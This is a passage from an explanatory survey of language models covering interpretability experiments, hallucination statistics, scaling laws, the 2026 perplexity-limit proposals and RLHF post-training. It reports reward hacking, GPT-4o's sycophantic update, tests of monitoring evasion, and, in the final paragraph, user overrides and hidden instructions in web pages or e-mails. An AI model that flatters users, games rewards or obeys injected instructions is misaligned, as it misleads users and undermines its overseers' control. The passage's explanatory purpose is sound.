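When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the tool finds "spider" inside the model, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider component with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 was given the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 rose to the top of the tool's list at successively later layers. Further interventions confirmed that these were the layers at which each number mattered.

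Gurnee and colleagues call these word-like components a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a little information available to many processes at once. The workspace accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's vectors, but some tasks depend on it heavily. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. This changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

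Suppressing the strongest workspace components across many layers had a similarly uneven effect. Accuracy barely fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but dropped to nearly zero on two-step questions. On school mathematics problems, it fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because written text can replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

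This is probably the best evidence so far that large language models combine general-purpose intermediate results with a lot of routine text processing. But the tool finds only concepts that fit into a single token. A broader test swapped countries, months, animals and number words across many kinds of question. The swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger intervention, most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. The researchers also work for the company that sells the models, though they did consult outsiders. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.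 Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does.

### The dispute over understanding

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data, based on how words combine but without any reference to meaning. They argued that the model's fluency misleads people because they can't help reading intentions into well-formed sentences.

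One claim is that the network's mechanism relies on surface patterns alone. The swap experiments are strong evidence against this. If the network connected "Dallas" to "Austin" only by word association, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California shouldn't change its answer to Sacramento. One can still call the two-step route a very complicated statistical pattern, but then we can no longer use that label to predict what the network can't do.

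The other claim is about meaning, which on this view links words to things outside language. Experiments of this kind can't refute it, because they only show connections between representations inside the network. Claude's spider component, for example, connects to its representations of "eight" and "web". Training on images weakens the objection somewhat, since the network then has more than text to learn from, but it won't persuade someone who thinks meaning requires a body or a purpose. Anyone who defines understanding by what a system can infer and do will find plenty of it in these networks, though only in some areas.

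In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made a more testable criticism. They reasoned that a network trained to predict likely text should do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text, even if the task has an exact rule. When they asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, it succeeded 51% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable one, although the rule is equally easy in both cases.

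In a 2024 follow-up, the same team tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate when the correct answer was probable, and it needed fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

These results show that the training task affects the network's behaviour, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply learned the rule. But 13% on improbable sentences is far above what lucky guessing could achieve, which suggests that the network learned more than which text is likely. A person who deciphers bad handwriting also does better with familiar phrases. Both models are now old, and the size of the gap in 2023 is little evidence of how today's systems behave. It is still sensible to check for such a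 gap whenever a model does impressively well on familiar-looking problems.

### Why the network states falsehoods with confidence

Adam Kalai of OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3, a capable Chinese model, for his birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that they follow from ordinary statistics.

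Their starting point is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Anyone with a language model can turn it into a true-or-false classifier: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and otherwise reject it. If this classifier makes mistakes on a test that mixes true statements and random falsehoods half and half, the model must also generate falsehoods. In symbols:

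$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate. The ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, $|V|/|E|$, is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays that the training text never mentions, the classifier's error rate is at best one half. Doubling that gives 1, so a calibrated model that gives a date will nearly always give a wrong one.

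A base model, a network that has only been pretrained, tends to have a small $\delta$, because if its probabilities were badly matched, rescaling them would lower its loss. Obituaries state dates of birth and rarely include "I don't know", so the training objective leads the base model to reproduce that confident style whether or not its parameters hold the date.

Kalai and colleagues can estimate how often this happens. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and stressed that the argument gives no reason to expect errors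 about arithmetic or about facts that recur in the text.

Some errors have other causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contained the word, which has one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, since it receives tokens such as "EEP" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Models also repeat some falsehoods from their training text.

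Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think the tests that developers compete on discourage this. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model that always guesses will outrank an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't.

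Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.9$, a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9, so answering with confidence $p$ earns $p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 90%. The argument about incentives is convincing, but it rests on the scoring rules, and they don't report training a model under the new rules to see how much the falsehoods decline.

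People disagree about whether hallucinations can ever be eliminated. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) cites mathematical proofs that they are inevitable for very broad classes of models. Kalai and colleagues reply to claims of this kind with a trivial counterexample, a system that combines a database of answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is nearly useless and would be a badly calibrated predictor of text. So a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, but it can't answer every question about arbitrary facts correctly.

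Majumdar argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much of the desired output the input determines. He thinks extra information, such as search results, can in principle close the gap to full reliability on factual questions, but that some of the gap is permanent in creative writing because readers want different things. The gap in creative writing has little to do with hallucination, since a poem that disappoints a reader isn't false. On facts, he and Kalai's group are closer than the word "inevitable" suggests, though Kalai and colleagues warn that search doesn't remove the incentive to bluff. If a search doesn't find someone's birthday, a model graded only right or wrong still has a better chance of scoring if it makes one up than if it admits it doesn't know.

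## What happens when the network, its data and its computation grow

Before training a large network, developers can estimate how well it will predict text. They train a series of smaller networks, measure the loss of each on held-out text and extend the curve. Researchers call the fitted formulas scaling laws. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) attributes most of the surge in AI investment during the 2020s to faith in these laws. Investors are paying for ability, but the formulas predict loss, and people still disagree about how closely the two are connected.

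### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, leaving embeddings out of the count. The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of data and in the computation, as long as neither of the other two was in short supply. For computation $C$ the relation was roughly

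$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. The network's shape, whether deep and narrow or shallow and wide, made little difference.

The computation for a training run is easy to estimate. Each token costs about two operations per parameter in the forward run and four in the backward pass, so with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens:

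$$C \approx 6ND$$

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The training took 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). A machine that performed a million billion operations per second would need ten years to do that many.

A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore has to choose between a bigger network and more text. Kaplan's team advised developers with ten times the computation to make the network about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 fits this advice, as it was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

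### A smaller network that beat a larger one

Two years later a team at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, concluded that networks like GPT-3 were much too big for the amount of text they had seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 networks for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

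The first number is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. The second term is the penalty for a finite network, and the third is the penalty for finite text. The team then trained a network called Chinchilla in line with its findings:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for finite network | Penalty for finite text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
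| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss slightly, but its extra training text lowers it by much more. GPT-3 had so little training text for its size that enlarging the network would have been an inefficient use of computation. According to the formula, doubling its parameters would have lowered the loss by 0.013, while doubling its text would have lowered it by 0.044 with the same amount of computation.

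This comparison is a bit unfair to GPT-3, because Chinchilla's training took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-3's. On GPT-3's budget, a network of Chinchilla's size could have trained on 750 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.97. So about half of the improvement comes from the better split and half from extra computation. Hoffmann and colleagues made a fairer comparison with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that took roughly the same computation to train. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Chinchilla answered 67.5% correctly and Gopher 60%.

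Chinchilla also needs only a quarter of Gopher's arithmetic for each token it produces. For a company with millions of users, that saving can matter more than the cost of training, so developers now often train small networks on far more text than they would under the formula. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, from 2024, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

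Two careful teams gave opposite advice, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attempts to explain why. These point to choices such as whether to count embeddings as parameters and how to tune the settings of each network. The paper's own experiments suggest that tuning matters most. The researchers trained networks of 4 to 34 million parameters under randomly chosen settings, such as the size of the training steps. When they kept the best of only 4 settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 a law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small networks are especially sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tunes its small networks badly can therefore get the slope wrong, and the error grows when it extends the line to a network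 thousands of times larger.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the 2022 formula's published constants fitted them poorly. Their new fit predicts a loss of about 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the smaller model still has the lower loss. But it raises the estimate of the lowest possible loss from 1.69 to 1.82, so Chinchilla is 0.16 above that minimum rather than 0.25. Claims about how much improvement is left are therefore not very reliable if they depend on where such a curve would end.

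### What the next improvement costs

Suppose a developer always splits the budget between parameters and text in the best way. Under the 2022 formula, the part of the loss above the floor then shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.15}$. (The exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 divided by 0.34 + 0.28.) Starting from Chinchilla, that gives approximately:

| Computation, compared with Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Improvement on the row above |
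|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | |
| 10 times | 1.86 | 0.07 |
| 100 times | 1.81 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 times | 1.78 | 0.04 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of the remaining gap, so the absolute gains keep shrinking. Halving the gap takes about 90 times the computation, and halving it again takes another 90-fold increase. With the 2024 constants, each halving takes about 50 times the computation.

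Sceptics call this diminishing returns, which is a correct description of the loss. Supporters reply that small reductions in loss have come with large gains in ability. This can happen because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in fifty is a hard step in an argument, and that training raises the probability of getting it right from 3% to 99%. If nothing else changes, the loss falls by 0.07. It would fall by the same amount if every token became 7% more probable, which no user would notice, so only tests of ability can show which kind of improvement has occurred.

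The test results mostly favour the supporters, though less dramatically than supporters sometimes suggest. The 2022 formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 0.06 below Gopher's, and this difference accompanied a solid but not transformative gain of 7.5 more correct answers per hundred on MMLU. Kearns looked at many models on a public leaderboard and found that scale predicted their scores so strongly that statistical attempts to extract a "general ability" from the results measured little except size.

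There is also no agreed unit for measuring gains in ability. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares prediction loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. It makes the same criticism of indexes built from many tests, where equal steps are equal only because of how someone constructed the scale. "Diminishing returns" is therefore well defined for loss, but for ability it has to refer to a specific task.

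### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They called these abilities emergent. In one of their examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters.

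Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the scoring. If an answer has five digits and the test gives credit only when all five are right, steady improvement on each digit looks like this:

| Accuracy per digit | All five digits right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

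The table assumes that errors on different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when they scored each answer by how close it came to the right one. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, both of which mark each answer as either right or wrong.

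This removes much of the mystery, but someone who needs a correct sum cannot use an answer with only four of its five digits right. For that person, the ability does arrive quickly. Developers can use the smooth score to anticipate the ability, but only if they thought to measure the right thing beforehand.

Scoring doesn't explain every case either. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared networks of different sizes at the same pretraining loss and found that they performed about equally. On some tests, including exam questions and school mathematics, all of them stayed near the level of guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2, even with smooth scores.

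Lourie and colleagues describe later work showing that networks trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. Yet an earlier study by Lourie found that as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. On some tasks, larger models did worse, and on others performance fell before it rose. Loss is therefore a good guide to which of several networks trained on the same text is more capable, but a poor guide to what a network will be able to do once its loss is lower than any reached so far.

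### The bitter lesson and the age of research

The general argument for scale is older than the scaling laws for language models. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that over seventy years AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and general methods that could use more computation overtook these programs. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, he thought researchers should favor search and learning, which can use any amount of it.

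Some evidence from language models supports him. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) separates the contribution of better methods from that of more computation. Better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance in somewhere between 2 and 22 months, but the growth in computation still contributed more to the overall improvement.

Sutton argued for general methods that can use more computation, but his argument doesn't imply that any particular method will keep improving as it is scaled up. He doubts that language models are the right method. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn from what people have written, and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

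Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought the age of research had now returned, with bigger computers. Companies had liked scaling up pretraining because they could spend money on it and be fairly sure of getting a better model. But the supply of text is limited, and he didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. A year earlier he had told a conference that pretraining as we know it would end. This view suits him because his company has less computation than its largest rivals and has to compete on ideas. But he also helped start the age of scaling, so he had little reason to underrate it.

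### What happened after GPT-4

Until recently, outsiders had to judge such claims from products and rumours. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured them on a fixed, held-out snapshot of its own code (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). Pachocki calls the measure log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. These losses cannot be compared with Chinchilla's, which were measured on different text.

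Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. He replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he also set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
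|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest example here to a test of scale alone. OpenAI described it as its largest model so far. Its loss was lower than GPT-4o's and its score was ten points higher, as the scaling laws had led people to expect. But o1 and o3 scored higher still with almost no improvement in pretraining loss. OpenAI had trained them to reason at length, using methods described in the section on practice and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. Developers paid 75 dollars per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and OpenAI stopped offering it to them after less than five months.

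The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could get more for its money from post-training. Anthropic's models also improved without much change in pretraining. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, seemingly because of reasoning models.

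Sutskever's account fits the record well up to the end of 2025. Bigger pretraining runs were no longer the best use of resources, and a new idea had produced much of the progress. The record is also consistent with Sutton's lesson, since reinforcement learning is a general method that can make use of more computation. It fits much less well with the expectation that larger pretraining runs would be enough by themselves.

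Then pretraining improved quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, which tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and eleven months at the later one. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, though they are nearly three years apart, and that GPT-6.2 is far ahead of both.

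Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to AI automating the work. A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a less exciting version in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused computation available. To support this, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

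That explanation seems the most natural. If it is right, the recent steep trend partly reflects catching up, and extrapolating it years ahead would be a mistake. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 over the roughly three and a half years since GPT-4 averages about 0.04 a year, which is faster than the early trend but far slower than the recent one.

The shape of the curve might also be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry, and thezvi, who doubts it, notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the penalties for a passage add up to 300. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 300 tokens, the loss per token is 1.00. If a new tokenizer cuts it into 270, the loss is 1.11, although the network predicts the passage just as well. This would make the models after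 GPT-4 look worse than they were and the early line look too flat. It couldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

So pretraining was not finished, and Sutskever's remark about its end now looks premature. His label for the new period, "research with big computers", describes it reasonably well. If the exponent from 2020 applied to this code, reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 by scale alone would take about 30 times the computation, and more if the loss has a floor. IT之家 reports that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. That limit is about 300 times GPT-3's computation and about five times what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Better methods and data must therefore account for much of the improvement, at least at Anthropic.

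### Perplexity as a common measure

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal. He regards prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways of drawing out an intelligence that comes mostly from pretraining, so he thinks loss is the best guide to how AI is advancing. Free Press Journal lists the abilities he links to each level:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | What OpenAI's models could do |
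|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | hold a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | make good use of written-out reasoning |
| below 0.8 | far stronger work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | solve open problems in mathematics |

He expects more such changes between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. He also warns that AI may speed up pretraining research as soon as 2027. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal does not specify what the safety milestone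 is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

The list of abilities was made in hindsight. Pachocki stresses that it wasn't obvious beforehand which ability would appear at which level, as one would expect from the research on emergence. The order also doesn't prove that the lower loss caused the new abilities because, as thezvi remarks, everything about these models was improving at the same time, including the training after pretraining.

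This later training is the biggest gap in the proposal. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the essay concedes that longer reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to IT之家, he thinks developers could manipulate the figure, and that a cap on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in unwanted ways.

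A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, 2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose two models answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. One gets nine right and is 99.9% confident in every answer, including the wrong one. That mistake adds 6.9 to its total penalty, so its average penalty is 0.69. The other gets eight right and is 80% confident in every answer, so its average is 0.50. The less accurate model has the lower loss because it is less confident when it is wrong.

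Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing one company's models over time. Companies use different tokenizers, but they could correct for this by dividing the total penalty by the length of the text in bytes, as Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has suggested. Differences in training data are a bigger problem, because loss closely matches ability only when the data is the same. A model trained mostly on code will do well on a test made of code but may be no better at law or medicine. In the only direct comparison so far, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819. According to thezvi, that is close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

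Microsoft's result shows that another company can use the test, but it doesn't check OpenAI's own figures. Outsiders have neither the private code that makes up the test set nor the base models. METR's analysis starts from the numbers OpenAI published, and Anthropic measured its curve itself. Outsiders also can't tell whether a newer model's training data included code very similar to the test, which would lower its loss without making it more capable elsewhere. IT之家 reports that Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including ability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies.

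## How a text predictor becomes an assistant that can use tools

After pretraining alone, a network continues text, and in text a request is often followed by something other than an answer. Fortune (2022) reported that if someone asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might write more requests of the same kind. That is a reasonable prediction, because such a request could easily come from a list of exercises. When a prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments.

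The frog comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT later that year.

### Turning rankings into a reward

About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, already makes the network answer questions. But writing a good answer takes much longer than picking the best of several.

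So for 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. From the pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a copy of the network with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score $r$ for an answer. The penalty for one pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred and $r_l$ the score of the other. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, meaning that the reward model gives the contractor's choice a probability of 73%, and the penalty is 0.31. Had the contractor chosen the other answer, the penalty would be 1.31. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

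Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70%. A better reward model could improve little on this as long as people disagreed this much.

In the last step the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. The danger is that the reward model is only an approximation of the contractors' taste. A network that pushes hard enough for a high score will find odd texts that score well and that nobody likes. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model of the first step:

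$$R = r - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this step, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises drift from $\pi_0$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a strange answer that scores 3.0 but has become 100,000 times as likely loses 1.15, leaving 1.85. An ordinary answer that scores 2.5 and has become ten times as likely loses 0.23, leaving 2.27, so training favours the ordinary answer.

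Training on preferences also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into this training reversed much but not all of the decline.

### Why people preferred a much smaller model

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time.

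Contractors who had produced no training data had much the same preferences, so the model had not merely learned the habits of one team. But the contractors were judging usefulness, so a small model that attempts the task beats a large one that writes another exercise instead, whatever knowledge the large one contains. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

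### Does post-training add ability?

OpenAI suggested in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, which OpenAI thought was too little to teach the model much that was new.

The small budget is weak evidence, since one sentence can teach a network a fact, but the experiments are better evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen opening that prompted it to follow instructions, InstructGPT's share of wins against it fell from 85% to 71%, so a few lines of text achieved part of what tuning had. InstructGPT also answered questions about computer code and followed instructions in French, although more than 96% of its tuning data was English and very little concerned code. Contractors can't have taught it French with so few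 examples. A year later, researchers at Meta got a good assistant by tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 well-chosen examples, which also suggests that most of an assistant's abilities come from the training before tuning.

The mathematics supports this up to a point. Leaving aside the pretraining text, the model that earns the highest average $R$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r/\beta}$$

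Reinforcement learning of this kind changes the probabilities of answers the starting model could already give, and an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores 0.5 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148.

But softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, which blurs the distinction between bringing out an ability and adding one. If a model would write a correct proof once in a million attempts, then for a user it can't do the proof. If training raises the chance to one in two, the practical result is the same whichever description we use. "Unlocking" seems right for the tuning of 2022, which mostly changed the manner of the answers, but it doesn't fit all post-training since. OpenAI's o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher on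 Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, after much reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The next section covers this kind of training.

### What has replaced the human rankings

The formula for the best model also yields a shortcut. Solved for the reward, it gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the penalty for a pair becomes

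$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets developers train the language model on the rankings directly, without a reward model and without generating new answers during training. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several related methods, including one that needs only a judgement of whether a single answer is desirable, rather than a pair of answers to compare.

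In 2022 Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a model instead of people to rank answers by harmfulness. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model then uses the same principles to choose the better of two answers. Outsiders can read the principles, whereas the preferences of 40 contractors are hard to inspect. But the judging model can still misapply a principle thousands of times before anyone notices.

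All these methods train a model to give answers that a judge prefers, and judges sometimes reward the wrong things. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, which taught the reward model to score hedged answers higher.

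People also like hearing that they are right. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that answers that matched a user's stated views were more likely to win comparisons, and that people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written agreeable answer over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company traced part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model judge trained on people's preferences may well have the same weakness.

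### The software around the model

Van Duijn and colleagues use the term "harness" for the program that surrounds a model and controls how it is called. Almost everything a harness adds works by changing the text the network receives.

Post-training teaches the model to prioritize OpenAI's system instructions, for example about tone or forbidden subjects, over the user's message. But the network receives both as tokens in one sequence, so this priority is a learned tendency, and users can sometimes override it with a cleverly worded message. A web page or e-mail can also contain hidden instructions, and a model with access to someone's mailbox may follow them.

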